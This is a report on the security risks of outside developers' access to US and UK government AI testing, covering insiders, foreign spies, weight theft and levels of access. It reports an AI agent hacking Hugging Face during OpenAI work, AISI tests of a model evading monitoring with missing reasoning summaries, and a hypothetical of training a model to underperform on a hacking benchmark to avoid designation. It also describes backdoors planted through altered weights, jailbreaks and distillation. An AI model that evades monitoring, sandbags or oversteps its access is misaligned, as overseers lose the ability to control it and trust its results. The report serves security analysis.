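# Security risks of giving outside developers access to government AI systems: insider threats, foreign adversaries and hacking

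## How government AI testing programs work and where outsiders come in

Governments run testing programs to learn what advanced AI models can do and what risks they pose, often before the public can use them. In the United States, the programs are run mainly by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber agency. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does this work. All three depend on outside developers, meaning companies, contractors and researchers outside government whose staff, models, code or tools enter a testing program.

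That dependence opens access in two directions. Outsiders, and the things they bring with them, enter government systems, where they might reach secrets or networks unrelated to the test. Government staff, in turn, receive valuable models, which they could leak, steal or store badly. The most sensitive part of a model is its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. Security specialists call the unauthorized copying of weights or other data out of a system exfiltration.

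### Why governments test, and why they need help

Much of the case for testing AI models rests on the risk of hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The other lasting concern is chemical and biological weapons. When a chatbot refused to help four AISI experts make anthrax, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe, according to the same report. Developers run such tests on their own models, but Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who founded AISI, says that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

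Governments do not own the models and mostly cannot demand access to them. Britain's AISI has no regulatory power, and the American arrangements are voluntary. Skilled people are also scarce. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The Times report puts AISI's government backing at £360 million and the American center's 2026 funding at about $10 million. The sums are not strictly comparable because only the American one is annual, but a center with $10 million will have to rely on outsiders for much of its expertise.

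### CAISSI and its agreements

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it its present name in 2026. As of May 2026 it had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Lawmakers had drafted bills to change that but had passed none.

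The center gets access to models through agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST's announcement that day, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest official account of the arrangement. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the center convenes. Staff from other departments may therefore work on a model that a developer submits to the Commerce Department.

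Developers also "frequently" supply the center with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. These models are useful because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that OpenAI released in September, reports that the model scored 63 percent on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. When OpenAI counted each refusal or evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. That figure is an upper bound. To find the true score, testers need a version that does not refuse, which is also the version a thief would most want.

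NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's tasks as leading *unclassified* evaluations and coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. According to the announcement, however, the agreements also "support" classified testing. Neither document explains who would run a classified test under the agreements, whose computers would be used, or whether the developer's engineers would be present.

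According to the same page, voluntary agreements are also expected with private evaluators, not just model developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the center partnered with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. People also move from AI companies into government. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up Anthropic equity to become the center's director but lost the post after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in open dispute with the administration.

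### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework for early access to models. The process has four steps.

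The agencies first "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a standardized test, and this one covers only hacking ability. The agencies also set a threshold score and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The threshold is also secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

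The director of the NSA next decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others, whether a model reaches the threshold to be designated a "covered frontier model." Developers can decline to join the program but can't decline the designation, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. On paper, the Treasury and CISA share the job of building the test, so power is somewhat less concentrated than the objection implies, but the NSA still makes the final decision. The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MITRE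 and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. This would add another group of outsiders to the process, though they have secure facilities and long-standing defense contracts.

Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements." This is the order's only text on how the government must protect what it receives. It lists the right hazards, including insiders, but doesn't specify which protections are "appropriate." An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

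In the last step, the government and the developer together choose trusted partners, organizations that get the model before the public so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order's wording, the 30-day window closes when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners," although press accounts often describe it as a window before public release. Public release comes after the partner stage, and the order doesn't limit how long that stage lasts or how many organizations it includes. The Federation points out that there are no public criteria for who qualifies.

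The section rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance. In practice, requests and requirements have been harder to tell apart. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model while officials were still building the framework, and that the company did so but told staff this was not its preferred way of working.

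The White House finished the framework around the start of August but has not published it, so its contents are known only from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Officials from several offices review each model and prefer versions close to release over early ones. The framework also has rules on secure storage and on logging who opens a model.

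The NSA's interest in AI models goes beyond testing. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience in August, "We want access to all the models." Under a separate national security directive from June, intelligence and defense agencies must get the most advanced models to their personnel without delay. The NSA therefore decides which models count as dangerous while also being eager to use them, and a developer may find it hard to distinguish access for testing from access for use.

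### AISI

Britain's institute is older than the American order and more hands-on. Sunak announced it in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, some months after a Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has about 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its red team, which simulates attacks, recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

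AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It tests finished models and does not receive information about how developers train them. It has close links to British intelligence. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and the institute works with the national security agencies on emerging threats. The NSA's British counterparts have said that they have access to Mythos through AISI, according to Axios' April *Scoop* (2026). A company that submits a model to the institute should probably assume that people outside the institute will use it too.

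### One model, from submission to report

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented model to have gone through both the US and British testing programs. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cyber capability, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed Astra before release and called the process productive, but he did not describe what the government received. More is known about the British testing because OpenAI published AISI's results. Where information about Astra is missing, this section draws on other cases.

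Under the order, a developer first contacts the government while its model is still in development, to ask whether the model will count as covered. Someone then has to run a classified test on the private company's model. If officials tell the developer's staff the result or the threshold, outsiders will know a government secret. Testing the model over a connection to the company's servers would send classified questions to those servers. The order does not specify which of these happens, or whether another arrangement avoids both.

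Then the developer provides access, and government staff use the model for the first time. Defense One lists several possible meanings of "access" for the NSA: using the model through a service that the company controls, running a copy inside a government environment, or having it for security tests of classified networks. With a company-run service, the weights stay on the company's machines. With a copy inside government, the weights or some sealed form of them have to move, and the developer's software and perhaps its engineers are likely to move with them. At that point an outsider comes into contact with a government system. AISI's testing of Astra fits the company-run pattern, because it went through what OpenAI calls the user API, which lets a customer's program send requests to a model on the company's own machines. Some of the NSA's access to Anthropic's models also seems to depend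 on the company, since parts of the agency temporarily lost the use of Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute.

Contractors write some of the government's AI tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing infrastructure, unveiled DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 joint research agreement with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts wrote 600 questions on topics such as synthesis procedures and molecular design, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner might ask them. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time, while the best was right about 67 percent of the time. The models usually answered even questions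 they had identified as potentially dangerous.

Scale keeps the test data secret because a model that has seen a test in training will score too well on it. Scale is a contractor, and its staff wrote the questions, so an outsider is shaping a test that the government will rely on. The public descriptions do not show whether Scale's staff logged in to government computers to write the questions or only delivered files.

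Tests run in a testing environment, which consists of the computers, networks, tools and data that the evaluators set up. In simple tests the model answers questions, while in harder ones it gets tools and a goal and acts over many steps. AISI, for instance, has a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Even if the model's weights stay on its developer's servers, the commands it issues in such a test run on the tester's machines, so the developer's product is acting inside a government system. Evaluators therefore run those commands in a sandbox, a closed-off computing space meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it.

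AISI's work on Astra shows how much evaluators can depend on the developer even then. The institute ran four question-and-answer evaluations of features that would help a model evade monitoring. In one, Astra obeyed instructions about the content of its own written reasoning on 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for its predecessor. The institute did not complete the many-step tests and noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It had intended to monitor models during hacking tests by reading summaries of their reasoning, which the developer's interface supplies, but it reported that up to 80 percent of Astra's summaries were missing on long simulated attacks.

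Besides government testers, several private organizations had access to the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received versions of Astra that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, with the production filters off. Irregular, a security company, ran hacking tests without public internet access. Four private red-teaming organizations had a special testing connection that showed them which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI arranged that work itself, and nothing in its account suggests that these firms entered government systems. But each organization with access is another place investigators would have to check if a pre-release model leaked.

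After a test, AISI's red team shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and then, in the words of the team's leader, Xander Davies, will "report something back to us." Until the fix is in place, the findings are working instructions for defeating a product that many people may already use. In the United States, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish review results or even say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A June letter from Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter* (2026), cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

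### Four sources of danger

Public records show fairly well which organizations take part in government AI testing, but not how many employees of outside developers hold accounts on CAISI, NSA or AISI systems, what those accounts give access to, or whether the developers' engineers work inside classified facilities. Even companies in the American process lack some of this information. Axios's *Scoop* (September 2026) reports that people familiar with the process still did not know how to engage the government or who has access to the models. Any account of the risk therefore has to rely partly on inference from how the programs are set up, which suggests four kinds of threat.

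Insiders are people with authorized access who misuse it, on purpose or through carelessness. They may work for the government, a developer or a contractor. Every contact in Astra's path creates insiders. The usual defense is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

Foreign states have reasons to target both AI developers and the government agencies that test their models. Stolen model weights would save a rival years of work and a great deal of money, and a classified benchmark would reveal what American officials consider dangerous. A state can recruit an insider, hack in remotely or, if it is an ally, receive access openly.

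Criminals and other hackers may want the same things but have fewer resources. They could avoid attacking an intelligence agency directly by going through a contractor's laptop, shared testing software or a model file, any of which may already provide a way into its systems.

The model under test is a separate danger, because evaluators give it tools, ask it to carry out attacks and often want its safeguards turned off. In 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded with strict new controls on its training and evaluations to close weaknesses the incident exposed.

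## What each kind of access exposes

Insiders, spies, hackers and misbehaving models can do only as much damage as their access allows. A tester who sends questions to a model over the internet exposes far less than one who keeps a copy of it, but also learns less about it. The risk of a particular test depends partly on what the testing program holds and which of those things the tester's access exposes.

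### What there is to steal or alter

Model weights are the most valuable item. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, explains that they combine the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids that expense. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which can perhaps be worked out from the weights. Foreign states and rival companies have the most use for a full copy, and Anthropic notes in describing its own security that stolen weights come without the protections a developer places around its model. Someone who alters the weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a chosen phrase, and the government would then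 be testing a model that the developer didn't build. Deleting the government's copy would do little harm, because the developer keeps the original.

Reduced-safeguard models attract a wider group of attackers, including criminals who could not run a frontier model on their own machines. For tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" variants, which lacked certain guardrails. Such a variant saves only some effort for a thief who has the weights of an ordinary model, since they can train away its refusals. It is much more useful to someone who has only a stolen login and can't retrain the model. An attacker could also secretly restore the safeguards, causing testers to record refusals and underestimate what the model can do.

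A foreign intelligence service could learn from the government's classified test questions and answers which hacking skills American officials fear most and which ones they have not thought to test. A developer could use them to prepare its model for the test. An attacker who changed the scoring code could move a model across the NSA's threshold in either direction, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice because they can't see the threshold or rerun the test. If the questions were lost altogether, the government would have to write new ones, and scores on the old and new questions would not be comparable.

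Testers also accumulate unpublished findings about models' weaknesses. Some of these are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed answers to most questions in a whole subject area. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security because of the American center's research, so the center presumably holds such findings too. UK AISI also holds details of some defenses. OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, internal policy guidance on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that watch for misuse. UK AISI has confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied non-public tools and safeguard details.

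Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software vulnerabilities and coordinates their repair. Hackers and spy services would want its list of confirmed but unpatched flaws, and deleting entries from the list would leave those flaws open for longer.

Training methods are worth most to organizations that can already train large models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), says that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can improve every model its new owner trains, while a stolen model can be used immediately but goes out of date. AISI does not receive information about training, but testers may still learn some. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through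 collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access at various stages of a model's development. A competitor that obtained a series of unfinished versions could learn what the company was changing.

A rival who obtained test results would learn how strong an unreleased model is. Foreign governments are also interested in these results, since NIST says one purpose of the center's agreements is to gain a clear understanding of international AI competition. Testers withhold some findings. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, NIST published only the American biology results because the British institute was not releasing its own.

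Test results can also decide whether a product reaches the market. In June 2026 the US government lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the company added safeguards, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic said that CAISI, as the American center was then called, had tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anyone who could alter such a finding could hold back a competitor's product or help an unsafe one reach the market.

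### The ladder of access

Which of these a thief can reach depends largely on what kind of access the tester has to the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, distinguishes three levels. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs, gray-box adds some of the inner workings, and white-box covers everything. Government testing fits a finer, five-step scale.

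At the lowest level of access, testers send queries and read the answers. This lets them find some dangers and try out jailbreaks, but they can only try so many prompts, and without seeing inside the model they may mistake why it answered as it did. A thief who takes over a tester's account can use the model as the tester could. The thief can also attempt distillation, which means training a copy of the model on its answers to a very large number of queries. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models. Some interfaces also return the probability of each possible next word, which gives the thief more information for training the copy.

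At the next level of access, the tester connects the same way, but the developer turns off the filters or swaps in a version of the model that does not refuse. The tester can then measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide, as refusals did in OpenAI's biology test of Astra. A stolen password exposes no additional files, but it lets a thief get help that would otherwise require a jailbreak.

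Fine-tuning, the third step, means training the model further on a small set of examples. Testers use it to draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and it is also a realistic way to imitate an attacker. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning efficiently undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. From this step on, an intruder can do lasting damage, because a poisoned model stays poisoned for everyone who uses it afterward, whereas a jailbreak's effect ends with the session. If the developer keeps each tester's altered version apart from its main model, the damage is limited to that version.

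A tester with access to internals can read a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) and perhaps its design. This makes it easier to find out what causes a behavior. An intruder with the same access can aim jailbreaks at specific weak points and learn how the developer built the model. Full read access includes the weights, and anyone who can read all of them can copy them unless something limits how much data can leave the system.

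At the highest level of access, the tester holds the model's weights. A government can then ask classified questions without sending them to a company, run as many trials as its computers allow and keep testing even if relations with the developer break down. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, quotes a commenter who argued that evaluators need resources on this scale to simulate what a thief could do with stolen weights. NTIA itself noted that testing through an interface reduces the risk to trade secrets and to controls against misuse.

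A leak of a model's weights is permanent, because a developer can cancel a login in seconds but can't recall a copied file. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

### What developers learn from the government's tests

A test can also reveal information to developers that the government would rather keep private. When an agency tests through a company's interface, the company can keep every prompt unless the agreement or the technology prevents it. Engineers who help run a test may see the questions. The executive order also lets agencies share their assessments with developers.

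A developer that knows an agency's test questions can train its model on the answers, and the agency then can't tell how well the model would do on new problems. This can also happen by accident, because prompts a company has logged can end up in the next model's training data.

A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, since it would spare the company the NSA's designation. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a hacking benchmark, and the threshold for designation is 50 percent. The developer knows a quarter of the questions, which are as hard as the rest on average, and trains the model to fail all of them. The score drops to 45 percent, so the model escapes designation even though it can hack almost as well as before.

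In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of AI companies and want auditors to protect their criteria against this sort of gaming. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, since a company that picks the measures can choose favorable ones and has less need to steal the criteria.

Telling developers nothing would waste much of the value of testing, though. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse its models for nuclear purposes. A company working alone would have found it hard to know what to look for. The classifier already runs on conversations with Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

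An agency can get some of both benefits by telling the developer what weaknesses it found but keeping its test questions secret. The developer can often fix a weakness from a description alone, and a model can't memorize answers to prompts its developer has never seen. This is harder with jailbreaks, because the prompt is itself the finding. Once an agency shares a jailbreak, it can check whether the developer blocked that prompt, but it needs new ones to learn whether the model is any safer.

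### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues set out the risks to developers in a grid called the Access–Risk Matrix. They built it through individual consultations and three workshops between October and December 2025, involving 39 experts in all. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

Each row is a kind of access and each column a risk. High means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps the attack materially, and Low means its contribution is indirect or limited. "Reconstruction" is learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one, "manipulation" is altering the model itself, and "weaponization" is using its abilities to cause real-world harm. "Persistence" is access that stays open after the agreed period ends. The table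 gives six of the eight rows. A dash means the authors saw no applicable risk.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponization | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
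| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The authors judge the ability to change a model's internals to be the most dangerous kind of access, and rank queries and evaluation data as the least dangerous. The two remaining rows cover a model's settings and the tools connected to it. They rate connected tools High for persistence because a backdoor in one could let an attacker keep coming back.

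The ratings measure how much each kind of access helps an attack, not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. Accidental exposure of test results and theft of model weights can therefore both be rated High, though the losses would be far from equal. The ratings are indicative and rest on expert judgment, published research and public incidents. Some of the threats are still theoretical.

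The matrix also covers only closed models and only testing by evaluation companies or independent researchers. It excludes government regulators and law enforcement, so applying its ratings to government testers such as the NSA or AISI goes beyond its scope. Much of it still applies, because a stolen password works the same way whoever it belonged to. But a government agency is probably a more tempting target for foreign spies than a small evaluation firm. The matrix also covers only the developer's property, not the government's. It ranks evaluation data near the bottom for overall risk, yet a classified benchmark may be what an agency least wants to lose.

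### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

The strength of defense needed depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defined five security levels, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The scale is based on interviews with 32 experts and a catalog of 38 ways to steal model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | One of the protections for weights |
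|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
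| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

Insiders are in RAND's third class of attackers even though they may have little money or skill, because they start with access that outsiders have to gain. In 2024 RAND considered the fifth security level out of reach and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Anthropic later described more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, a tier in its own safety policy. They are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, who correspond roughly to RAND's third class.

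Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme in 2026 to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They kept its attacker classes, consulted 20 experts and listed 44 methods of attack. Six are new and specific to know-how: drawing it out of people in conversation, exploiting former employees, watching from outside a building, watching from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned.

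Most of the additions reflect how small an insight can be. Weights fill terabytes, but a valuable technique may fit in a few sentences that someone can memorize. The additions therefore rely heavily on dividing information into compartments, so that few people know everything. The protection of insights is also scored separately from that of weights, so a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

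Both RAND reports address AI companies, but the comparison is also useful for governments, because test questions leak more like insights than like weights. A set of 600 questions, the size of Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, might be half a megabyte of text. Limiting a connection to one megabyte per second can protect the weights of a one-terabyte model, which would take more than 11 days to transfer, but not the questions, which would take half a second.

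### One model under different arrangements

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's interface. Suppose OpenAI had instead sent the weights to a government server, where testers could run, inspect and fine-tune the model. One can rate each arrangement by taking the highest rating for each risk among the matrix rows that apply. Hurel and colleagues don't prescribe this rule, but it makes sense if an attacker picks the easiest route. Only the query row applies to interface testing. For a fully open copy, the rows for reading internals, changing internals and infrastructure apply as well. For a sealed copy, which testers can query but not open, the query and infrastructure rows apply.

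| Risk | Developer's interface | Sealed copy on a government server | Fully open copy on a government server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Medium | Medium | High |
| Reconstruction | Low | Low | Medium |
| Manipulation | – | Medium | High |
| Jailbreak | High | High | High |
| Weaponization | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | High | High |
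| Persistence | Medium | High | High |

The number of High ratings rises from one to three to seven across the table. The sealed copy does fairly well, but its Medium rating for theft holds only while the seal is intact. If an intruder breaks the seal, the ratings in the last column apply.

The order is reversed for the government's own secrets. On the same scale, the risk of test questions reaching the developer would be High with the interface, because the interface sends them to the developer. The risk would be Low on a government server, provided that the developer's engineers don't see the questions and its software doesn't send them back. An agency with an unclassified test might therefore accept the interface, but one with a classified hacking benchmark may need either a copy of the model or a company facility cleared to hold the questions.

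Sending a copy of the weights to a classified government network raises the overall risk of theft, even if the network is more secure than the company, because the company keeps its own copy and a thief needs only one. The network might well be more secure, since RAND's fifth level calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. If each site had an independent 5 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one would be 9.75 percent. Deleting the government's copy after the test would bring the risk back down, but the White House order doesn't explicitly require the government to delete anything when its period of access ends.

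## People with authorized access

Whether a model stays on its developer's servers or moves to a government network, someone has to run it, write the test questions and read the results. Locks and passwords do little against these people because their work requires access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo that mainly urges agencies to treat AI models as possible insiders, cites a broad US federal definition under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly." The definition covers even a tester who breaks the rules for what seems a good cause.

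### Theft, sabotage, leaking and carelessness

A thief takes something to use or sell, such as a model's weights or a set of classified questions. A saboteur damages or alters something, perhaps by changing the scoring code so that a dangerous model looks safe. A leaker deliberately gives secrets to the press or the public. A careless person may cause what officials call a spill, the accidental disclosure of classified or sensitive information.

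A defense against one kind of harm may be useless against another. Backups undo most of the damage when someone deletes test results, but they don't help against theft. Software that blocks outgoing email will stop many people who would send data out through carelessness, but few who are determined to get it out.

Leaking is the hardest insider threat to judge from outside. In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers who it said had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). That is the employer's account, and employers tend to describe unwelcome disclosures this way whether or not the public needed to hear them. Most federal civil servants have had whistleblower protection since 1989, so a government tester who reports wrongdoing through the proper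 channels has a defense against retaliation. A developer's employees have less protection. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a bill that would protect AI companies' employees and independent contractors who report dangers or security flaws they reasonably believe exist. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it is still pending. Until a similar law passes, an engineer who sees a test go wrong may have to either stay silent or leak the information.

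### How an insider does harm

Deliberate harm usually requires a motive, access, an opportunity, an act and some way to hide it. For example, a contractor who writes hacking problems for a classified benchmark has access through the job, and might be motivated by money, a grievance, a cause or pressure from a foreign intelligence service. An opportunity arises when nobody is checking, such as in the last days of a rushed test. The contractor then copies the problems and hides the theft by renaming the file or choosing a time when large transfers are normal. An agency can intervene at any stage by screening people, limiting their access, having them work in pairs, blocking copies or keeping records they can't alter.

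*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts insider threats at AI companies into means, motive and opportunity, and counts the model itself among the means. Company insiders may have versions without the usual safety filters, which could help them build a weapon or attack a network. The same applies to anyone testing a reduced-safeguard model for a government. Such a tester could do serious harm just by asking the model for help, without copying any files. The questions might look like ordinary work, since testers routinely ask about weapons and hacking.

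Developers' staff who work on government systems have unusual access because they understand the model better than anyone supervising them. If an agency's copy crashes, the developer's engineer would probably be the one to fix it, and the agency may have nobody who can tell a repair from a change in how the model behaves. The engineer's employer also has an interest in the model scoring well. Carelessness may be more common than deliberate tampering, though. An engineer who takes an error log back to the office to find a bug could carry out classified questions with it, because logs often record the input that caused the error.

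Contract workers answer to two organizations. Their employer hires and fires them, while the agency often controls their accounts. If neither promptly tells the other when a worker leaves or changes roles, that person can keep access they no longer need. Contractors may also work for several clients, including the developers whose models they test.

Government testers have access to material from several competing companies. Someone who has spent two years testing unreleased models from five developers knows things that each developer would like to know about the others, and can remember much of it after leaving. AI companies also pay far more than AISI does, so testers have a legitimate reason to take jobs with them. Testers could learn even more under a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, which would require developers to give the NSA information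 about training as well as the models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### The Google engineer

None of the criminal cases described here involved a government testing program, but such programs rely on many of the same controls that failed, or that prosecutors say failed, in these cases.

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centers, so he had a legitimate reason to read secret documents. He uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023, according to the charges described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 stolen files and later more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, so they were mostly about how to build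 the machines that train models.

Prosecutors said Ding disguised the copying by pasting material into Apple's Notes application and converting the notes to PDFs, as ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported in 2024. Prosecutors also said another worker had scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it appear that he was there. Google learned of some uploads only in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first. Ding told an internal investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. Soon afterward he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then discovered that he had pitched his own startup to investors in China, and it brought in the FBI.

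In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

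Several of Google's controls failed. Its monitoring apparently did not detect company secrets once they had passed through a notes program, and its badge records showed only a card's location, which Google could mistake for the cardholder's. The company also relied on Ding to disclose his outside work, but prosecutors said he had links to two Chinese companies and did not tell Google about either.

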